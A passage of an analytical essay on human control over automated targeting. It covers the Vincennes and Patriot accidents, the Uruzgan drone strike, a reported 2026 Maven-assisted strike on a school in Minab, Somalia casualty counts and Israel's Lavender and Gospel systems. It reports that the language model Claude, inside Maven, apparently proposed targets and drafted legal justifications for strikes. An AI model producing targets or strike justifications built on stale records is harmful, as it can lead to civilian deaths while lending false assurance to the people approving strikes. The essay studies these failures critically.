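It matters which version is correct because they call for different remedies. The air warfare adviser accepted the reports of a descent because he had worked with the men who made them and "had no reason to doubt them". He trusted people too much and didn't check a readout in front of him. If the crew had instead distrusted good advice, the Navy should have taught crews to trust Aegis more. Fogarty recommended an option to put altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification control follow the aircraft. According to the Los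 Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Defense Secretary also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably was not. He believed Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label, since it was flying towards him from a military airfield and not answering. If Crowe was right, the rules and the geography largely determined Rogers's decision.

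Accounts from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provide some evidence against Crowe. Two of its crew recalled judging the aircraft to be an airliner, and the captain recalled deciding that the aircraft was no threat and turning his attention elsewhere. The Sides had similar radar data, but the aircraft was not flying towards it and it was not in a gun battle.

### Two allied aircraft in 2003

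In the Patriot accidents, by contrast, the first error was the machine's, and the crews trusted its output. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest explanation. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and the army asked his laboratory to assess what had gone wrong.

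CSIS's *Patriot* describes a Patriot battery as having a radar, a control station and several launchers. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been a target. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so the first guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles.

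Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Crews had learned to trust the system's classifications, and the rules allowed them to defend themselves against such a missile. Commanders responded to the accident by having units put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone had taken a second look.

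The second look failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missile's own seeker detected the F-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

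It is unclear who decided to attack the F-18. The director did not understand his own order as an order to fire, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. An army board still recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and the director's case seems to fit Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

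Hawley says that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to control directly, and often too short for a crew to get permission from the Air Force. He does not say exactly how many seconds either crew had. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the army's air defence centre, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

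### Why monitoring is harder than it looks

Vane had asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley answered that people are bad at staying alert for rare mistakes, a view Bode shares. When an unusual case arises, the operator has to work out what is happening before she can intervene, and she starts out knowing less about the situation than someone who has been controlling the engagement all along.

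Operators are also losing the practice they need to recognise mistakes. Those who classify aircraft themselves regularly see doubtful cases and learn from them, but those who monitor an automated system mostly see completed classifications. Suppose a battery sees ten aircraft a day, the system misclassifies one in a thousand, and three crews share the shifts equally. Each crew will encounter a mistake about once every 300 days, so a soldier who leaves after a year will have had about one chance to learn what a mistake looks like, and may not have recognised it.

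Simulators can supply some of the missing cases, but only those the instructors think of. Before 2003 the army's training consisted largely of what its own board criticised as "rote drills", in which crews practised set procedures until they qualified for duty. This left them as poor as the software at handling anything the designers had not foreseen. After 1991 the army had also cut training time and used less experienced crews, on the common assumption that a more automated system requires less expertise. Hawley argues that it usually requires more, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and how the system reaches its decisions, and that a system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

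He recommends building up trust case by case, training crews on hard examples, and testing how people and the machine work together while engineers can still change the design. He would keep automatic mode, since a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. He is unsure what "adequately trained" could mean for this kind of supervision. The army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but the same kinds of incident still occurred when later tests departed from the script.

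### Patriot and Aegis compared

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributes much of the difference in how crews use Patriot and Aegis to doctrine and training. The accidents partly support this. The army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question, while Rogers, the captain of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes, treated the computer as one source among several and relied mainly on what his officers told him.

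Training explains less convincingly which crews make mistakes. The Vincennes had the highest readiness rating, and two months before the shootdown its crew had practised picking out hostile aircraft among ordinary traffic, although it had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. Hawley complains that the army reassigns Patriot crews before they become proficient, but the Vincennes's air warfare adviser had the kind of experience he wants, with five years on the ship, and did not look at the altitude readout. Experienced operators may learn to question a machine but still accept what a trusted colleague tells them.

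The two systems also do different jobs. It took about seven minutes for the Airbus to come within range of the Vincennes and be hit, while ballistic missiles leave less time, so the army's doctrine was partly a response to its targets. With two services, different threats and a handful of accidents, nobody can say how much of the difference is due to doctrine. A change of doctrine within one system would be better evidence, and the Patriot's doctrine changed in 2003. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles in that war. But there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the new rule was never tested.

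### How thin control became normal

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures in which crews shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They think these accidents stem from a long-term change in which designers automated one task after another, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. This left operators with a role that they argue was small but impossibly complex. Armed forces adjusted their procedures after accidents without asking whether the automation was wise. By operating the systems for decades, they established an unspoken norm that a person who can do little more than veto the machine counts as being in control.

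Bode and Watts point out that when a system works at machine speed, the difference between approving an attack and only being able to veto it can disappear, because an operator with a few seconds and no independent information will probably approve.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has distinguished certain air defences from the weapons it opposes, on the grounds that they work in fairly controlled settings, target munitions rather than people, and can be overridden. The F-18 case is a strong counterexample, because the system was aiming at a munition and an officer had the power to override it, yet it still destroyed a crewed aircraft.

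Bode and Watts's claim about a norm is harder to establish because, by their account, policymakers leave the norm unstated, so the evidence has to come from practice. Armed forces may have accepted limited human control of air defences only because missiles are fast. Governments would support the claim if they began to cite air defence as a precedent for weapons that don't have to counter fast missiles. The Air Force's decision to take back authority over Patriot also shows that human control can increase again, at least after a serious accident.

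The Vincennes case fits Bode and Watts's argument less well, because Rogers had a real choice and exercised it when he held fire at 20 miles. But they also set three conditions for meaningful control: the operator must understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's output. The identification supervisor did not meet the first, because he did not realise which location his control was set to receive signals from, and Rogers was too busy with the gunboats to meet the third.

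### What accident reports leave out

The organisations that investigate these accidents have an interest in the result. Fogarty was on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for the operation. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would damage Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry, had already told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

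These interests do not seem to have distorted the main facts, since Fogarty's findings contradicted both the crew and Crowe. They may have had more influence on the conclusions that Aegis worked as designed, no American was culpable and Iran shared the responsibility. Crist issued a mild letter of censure to the air warfare adviser, and his superiors withdrew it. Fogarty also found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, but censors removed most of those rules from the published report, so outsiders cannot check that finding. The tapes also could not show what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their own consoles.

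Hawley has a different kind of stake, because he warned the army about automatic mode in 1992 and the accidents proved him right. His account is persuasive, but he is the main source of evidence for his own theory.

Inquiries also start from failures. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003, an alarming 18 per cent. That figure leaves out every aircraft that the system classified correctly and the crews left alone. It also doesn't show how often operators corrected the system, because a correction that prevents an accident usually isn't reported. Without these cases, researchers can't tell whether a crew that failed was worse than others or unlucky.

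Near misses would be useful evidence, but few people write them down. Hawley heard anecdotes of Patriot crews almost firing on friendly aircraft in 1991, and says the army left that war complacent. In the Gulf, 25 days before the Vincennes fired, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. The incident takes up one paragraph of background in Fogarty's report.

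## Records of mistaken strikes and counts of civilian deaths

A mistaken strike on a village can be much harder to discover than the loss of an airliner, because the attackers may believe for months that they killed fighters and the victims' families may have nobody to complain to. Outsiders can study only a few of these strikes closely. The public file on a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, has more than 2,000 pages, but most of what outsiders know about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, comes from leaks. A monitoring group has counted hundreds of strikes in Somalia but knows little about how operators chose the targets.

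### Four hours over Uruzgan

Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan police and soldiers near Kohd, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was empty, and in intercepted radio calls someone was telling fighters to prepare an attack. The crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village, then left to refuel. A Predator drone crew in Nevada watched the vehicles for almost four hours.

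Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* follows the crew through a transcript. At first the crew found no evidence that the vehicles were a threat. The vehicles then turned west, away from the troops, but the crew described even this turn in terms that suggested an attack.

| What the crew saw | How they described it | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
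| Three vehicles travelling together before dawn | A "convoy" | Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, were travelling together in the dark for safety |
| The vehicles turning west | "Flanking" | They were on their way to Kandahar |
| Objects in passengers' hands | Three rifles | The passengers had no weapons |
| A scuffle beside a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields" | Nobody found evidence of a hostile force |
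| Passengers praying | "This is their force" | They were civilians |
| Young people near the vehicles | "Adolescents" | There were children at the scene |

Each description made the next one easier to believe. Taliban fighters and ordinary Afghan travellers would both pray at dawn, so prayer should not have helped the crew tell them apart, but the pilot took it as confirmation: "Praying? I mean seriously, that's what they do."

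Image analysts in Florida agreed that there were rifles, but they were watching the same video as the crew. They also reported more than once that they saw children. The crew disputed this, and after a long discussion with the controller who directed aircraft for the troops, the children were described as "adolescents", a category that restricted an attack much less. The controller said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. His argument depended on the rifles, so the mistake about rifles also weakened the best reason for caution, which was the presence of children.

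At 8:46, when the vehicles were 21 kilometres from Kohd, two Kiowa helicopters destroyed them on the authority of the ground force commander. The decision seems to have surprised the Predator crew, who were getting ready to fire on anyone who ran away. Nobody ran, and the passengers surrendered. Someone reported women near the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25. Most news reports put the number of dead at 27, while the US military's inquiries put it at up to 16.

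This happened seven years before Maven began, so this crew, like the helicopter crew in Baghdad in 2007, made its mistakes without recognition software.

### Competing readings of the transcript

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the first inquiry, named four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the ground commander's decision to attack, and poorly defined terms. He accused the crew of a bias towards using force and of failing to pass on assessments accurately. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who then investigated the crew separately, agreed with McHale about what had happened but thought McHale had exaggerated the crew's importance.

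The public saw these documents in an order that favoured McHale's view of the crew. The military released his summary in May 2010. Otto's heavily redacted report came out about a year later, along with an almost complete transcript of the crew's conversations. McHale's full report and the interviews behind it followed roughly a year after that, so in the meantime readers had little context for the crew's remarks.

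Derek Gregory, who has written about the strike several times, sees it as an example of the one-sided closeness he finds in drone crews generally. He thinks the crew filled the gaps in the video with threats because they regarded the Afghans as strangers. In *Embodying Algorithmic War* (2017), the political theorist Lauren Wilcox argues that race and gender affect perception throughout the whole system of people, cameras and data. She doubts that better algorithms would remove prejudice. The category "military-aged male", for example, makes a man's sex and age part of the case against him before anyone has looked at what he is doing.

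The remark about prayer strongly supports both readings. But the crew also knew that the Taliban were calling for an attack nearby, which would have made any crew suspicious of vehicles at night. To judge how much each influence mattered, researchers would need to compare this mission with similar ones that had no such warning, but no other drone operation has a public file as detailed as this one.

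Holder objects to treating the crew as representative of the American drone programme. He works in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make sense of what they are doing in practice. His example is an exchange a minute before the strike, when the sensor operator told the intelligence coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* presents this as a reminder to focus on the business at hand, which readers will probably take to mean killing the target quickly.

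But the coordinator had no part in aiming a weapon, and the helicopters were going to attack first. The crew's safety observer explained to investigators that when events were moving fast, crews typed "kill chain" in the mission's chat room to tell everyone to post only essential information. The sensor operator was teasing a younger colleague about remembering to type it.

Holder admits that this example is fairly innocuous. It shows the risk of guessing at jargon, but the remark about prayer contains no jargon, so the example does little to change its meaning. Clearing the chat room keeps important messages visible, but it could also discourage an analyst with a last-minute doubt from typing it.

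His stronger argument is that the transcript leaves out many of the people who had more power over the outcome. The military combined the crew's intercom with their radio channel to make the transcript, so it includes what the crew said and heard. The controller appears only when he is talking to the crew or on their channel. Someone who reads only the transcript will naturally conclude that the crew caused the strike.

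The crew contributed to the attack, and Holder calls much of their conduct reprehensible, but they did not authorise it or carry it out. A command post could have asked, without seeing the video, why three vehicles that were 21 kilometres from the troops and had been driving away from them for almost three hours were still a threat. The crew's prejudice can explain why the vehicles looked hostile on the screen, but it cannot explain why nobody who could check their position on a map stopped the strike.

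### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, although President Trump claimed otherwise.

Published death tolls for the Minab strike differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, according to Egypt Independent. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave a total of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. Since 168 appears both as the number of children and as the total, someone may have miscopied it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found 157 deaths. That is probably the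 best figure to use, because it is recent and comes from neither side in the war. Bloomberg's figure of 123 covers only children.

The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website.

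According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, at least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The special operations staff in Anbar had lost information in much the same way, by filing it where nobody choosing targets would look.

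The normal procedure included a check that should have caught this error. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, which carries a New York Times report, explains that intelligence officers are expected to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency data on a target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency had paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may help explain why the record was so old. US Central Command then used the old record to produce coordinates. The missiles hit the place they were aimed at, so they were accurate in one of Suchman's two senses but not in the other.

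### Maven's part in the strike

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. People could still have put the site in the database years earlier, since a program that ranks database entries can recommend a wrong one without making any mistake in image recognition.

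Reports differ on the role of Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times report says it does not directly create targets. Military Times reports that Claude also drafted a legal justification for each strike. If it drafted one for the school strike, it presumably relied on the same false record, so a lawyer reading the draft would have had no new reason to doubt the target.

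In March, former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had supplied Maven with old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, reached a similar view, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a later Bloomberg account, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation named faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening attack that left less time to finalise targets.

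Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. A source told Bloomberg that the company has since built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers may have missed. If so, the software could perhaps have done what the staff expected of it, though by Palantir's account it was never responsible for doing so.

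The two explanations conflict less than they appear to, because the former officials described where the error came from and the investigators explained why nobody caught it. Relying too much on a machine is also a human mistake. On present evidence, the investigators' account deserves more weight because they had access to the inquiry and the former officials may not have. If the investigators are right, this was automation bias, because staff missed what Maven had not flagged.

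The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. The platform used to develop targets contained alerts about it. If that platform was Maven, its users could hardly have relied on the absence of an alert. But it may have been a separate system, in which case some staff could have skipped a check in one program because they expected another to catch any error. Staff who took the lack of an alert to mean the intelligence was sound need to know what the program does not check, while staff who ignored a warning may simply need more time or a different order.

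An approver with more time but the same information on screen might still have approved the strike on the school. The record listed it as a military site, the coordinates matched the record, and any legal draft would have been consistent with both. A recent satellite picture would have given the approver a good chance of noticing the playground. Access to a separate source, and a habit of checking it, probably mattered more here than extra time with the summary.

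Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with artificial intelligence (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their concern, because a human may have approved it at every formal stage. The case does not show that speed alone caused the approvers to fail, since the false record could have been corrected years earlier.

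More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings, although an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In October the report was still unpublished, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

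The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The finding concerns whether the attack was lawful, but doesn't cover what the approving officer saw or how long he or she looked at it. The published accounts don't identify the officer.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examines whether Maven's arrival in Somalia in December 2017 reduced harm to civilians, as it might have if Maven improves targeting. He published the analysis jointly with The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The third row of the table is derived from the first two.

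| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Airwars compiles its database from Somali and American news, military statements, other monitoring groups, freedom of information requests and Somali social media. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) extracted 329 likely US airstrikes from this database. US Africa Command had claimed 245 of them.

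The remaining 84 are based on other people's reports, which is why Airwars uses the term "alleged strikes". Airwars keeps its minimum death counts deliberately low, but they still depend on whether people in territory held by the armed group al-Shabaab were able to report deaths.

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weak evidence. The published fractions correspond to roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

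The number of strikes had begun to rise before Maven arrived. Amnesty International, cited by Mail & Guardian, counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explains that this removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty before a strike.

That change came during the period before Maven, so that period mixes about fifteen months under the stricter rules with nine under the looser ones. A fairer comparison would start in March 2017 and compare the nine months before Maven with the months after. Airwars records the date of each strike, so researchers could try this, but they would have only a few dozen strikes for the first period. Commanders may also have chosen different kinds of target as the campaign grew.

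It is also unclear how much anyone used the software. Lawfare reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. While disconnected, it could not have made their strikes more or less deadly. The Airwars version of the article, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), dates Maven's introduction but does not identify the strikes that involved it, because that information is classified.

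The military may not always know which strikes used the software either. Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, according to Airwars, and the Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty from them. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command, when asked about the use of artificial intelligence in those strikes, said it "did not know". Without a record of which strikes used the software, even an investigator with full security clearance could not properly compare them with strikes that did not.

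Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of artificial intelligence across a large enough sample. His narrower claim, that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, is fair. The counts do not establish that Maven increased harm, because it may have had a modest benefit that looser rules outweighed. US Africa Command replied to Amnesty's earlier research that the findings did "not appear likely based on contradictory intelligence", which disputed the deaths themselves but did not address what caused them.

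### Judging an operator by the result

Civilian deaths do not prove that the operators made a bad decision. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The investigators acknowledged the deaths but found that the operators had followed standard procedures. If they were right, the fault may lie in the procedures, and punishing the crew would leave the next crew just as likely to kill someone by mistake.

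A good result proves equally little about how carefully an officer reviews targets. Suppose 95 per cent of an automated targeting system's nominations are correct. One officer approves everything. Another studies each nomination, rejects three out of every five wrong ones and never rejects a correct one. After 20 nominations each, the first officer has a 36 per cent chance of having approved no wrong targets, while the second has a 33 per cent chance of having approved at least one. After 1,000 nominations each, they would have approved about 50 and 20 wrong targets respectively. The difference would then be obvious, but only if someone had established who all the targets were.

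Like the inquiries into air defence accidents, records of strikes also leave out the attacks that an operator prevented.

Reviews of individual incidents can reveal more than casualty counts because they show how a mistake happened. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents to identify how civilian deaths happen. In one incident, a pilot had correct information about a threat but applied it to the wrong location, where there were civilians and friendly forces. The review suggests a specific check that might have prevented the casualties.

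Shabibi describes a strike in which the software's role is unusually clear. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was judging the people in it to be a threat.

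An investigator can't tell whether the commander's control was more than nominal, in Bode's sense, without knowing what he could see and how long he had. The Uruzgan file contains some of this information about the people around the drone crew, because investigators interviewed them. The Pentagon could provide it for Minab by publishing its report with what the approving officer's screen showed and the time of each action.

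## Testimony from Israeli intelligence staff about Gaza

Israeli intelligence staff have told reporters what they checked before approving targets in Gaza and how long it took, whereas there is no such public evidence for Minab. Most spoke anonymously because describing military technology without the government's approval is a crime in Israel.

Much of the testimony comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including air force and military intelligence staff who had taken part in operations in Gaza. Some of them were describing earlier wars. *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7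 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using artificial intelligence to generate targets. The article calls five of them A. to E., and many of the most quoted claims come from B., a senior officer. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared these accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not add new witnesses.

The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

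### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

| System | What goes in | What comes out | Human step that sources described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Intercepted communications, satellite pictures, social media | Buildings, tunnels and other places to attack | An analyst reviews the recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people | A rating from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to be a militant | For suspected junior militants, someone checks that the target is male |
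| Where's Daddy? | Names of marked people and, apparently, phone locations | An alert when a marked person enters the family home | A targeting officer marks the house for bombing |

Developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and the software then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised a person's rating, as did changing phones or addresses often. People rated above a chosen threshold became potential targets. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender was troubled that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. Including data on their phone habits will tend to make the software flag other rescue workers.

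Gospel deals mainly with places. Its image recognition could search years of satellite pictures and find small changes that suggested a buried rocket launcher. A former military leader told the Post that this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes. Sources told +972 that Gospel also recommended attacks on the homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day.

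Officers copied names from Lavender's lists into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs. The sources said the army preferred to bomb these men at home, usually at night, because they were easiest to find there. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time and seemed like a serious decision only in retrospect.

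### What the reviewers checked

In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October, the army decided that it could bomb any member of the military wing at home, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

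About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then approved general use of the lists. According to the sources, officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. For a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was a man, on the reasoning that the armed groups had no women. B. said he could do this by listening to a voice, that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

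Checking for a male voice could not catch the errors that B. considered most common, in which a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the army bombed that man in his own home. Lavender also mistakenly marked police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and hearing a male voice would not rule out these errors either.

Approval also required someone to consider the expected harm to civilians, which the 20 seconds did not include. The Post's sources describe more varied practice, with vetting of a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender taking from three minutes to five hours. A rule had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people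 without confirming the prediction, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. The Post's reporting supports the claim that such minimal checks took place, but B.'s 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for one kind of target, not an average for the campaign.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military told +972 that it does not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people and that no such kill list exists. It called the systems auxiliary tools and said that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under its directives and international law. In a June 2024 statement, the IDF (2024) described its methods as big data processing, which it said militaries around the world use. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a University of Southern Denmark report (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), quotes the IDF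 as calling Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" in the same statement, and as saying that they help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. The military told the Post that, if anything, the tools had reduced harm to civilians.

These accounts may conflict partly because the two sides differ on what counts as an examination. A directive can require an analyst to verify each target while a busy unit accepts a man's voice as verification. But the accounts also contradict each other on whether the shortcut was allowed. +972's sources say the army itself approved it, and the military says its rules never allowed one.

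Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel policy institute in Washington, supports the military's description. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), he stresses that an analyst reviews whatever Gospel flags. But according to the Post, Israeli intelligence briefed him in 2021, so his account is better evidence of prewar procedure than of what staff did during the war.

Israeli officers have confirmed some of the testimony on the record. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, described a system that learned from known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. His description closely matches the sources' account of how Lavender works, but he did not say how carefully anyone reviewed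 the names.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two sides. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite its suggestion that Lavender was meant to store intelligence about persons of interest, but that the military may in practice have used it to validate targets. This seems plausible, since a database and a target list can contain the same names.

### 3,700 people and 206 hours

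Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. If 10 per cent of the marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. This is a reasonable first estimate, but it depends on several assumptions.

The 10 per cent error rate comes from a sample in which staff judged whether people were affiliated with Hamas, but nobody has published the standard they used. Elsewhere, +972 describes this 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing at all. A police officer employed by the Hamas government could be a correct result by the first standard and an error by the second. B. said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the list filled up with police and civil defence staff who posed little danger to soldiers. If the checkers counted such people as correct, more than 3,700 of the people marked were not in the military wing.

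The sample was also small. If it contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 per cent because of sampling error alone, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The estimate assumes that the same rate applied to the whole list, but the list's size changed with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate probably rose as the list grew.

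The 90 per cent accuracy figure can be roughly checked against Israel's estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were correctly identified, that would be 33,300 people, more than the estimated membership. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the estimate may have been too low. Otherwise, at least 7,000 of the marks, or 19 per cent, were wrong.

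None of these figures is a number of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. The Post reports that around 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. The table is calculated as if all of them reviewed names in 12-hour shifts, with one reviewer per name.

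| Time per name | Total work for 37,000 names | Work for each of 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 6 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 51 shifts |

In two weeks, 300 people could have spent about 80 minutes on each name. They had other targets to deal with, and presumably not all of them were analysts, so they had less time than that, but probably much more than 20 seconds. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would have taken him 20 minutes. He seems to have stopped after 20 seconds because the procedure required nothing more.

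### How the army set the number of civilians

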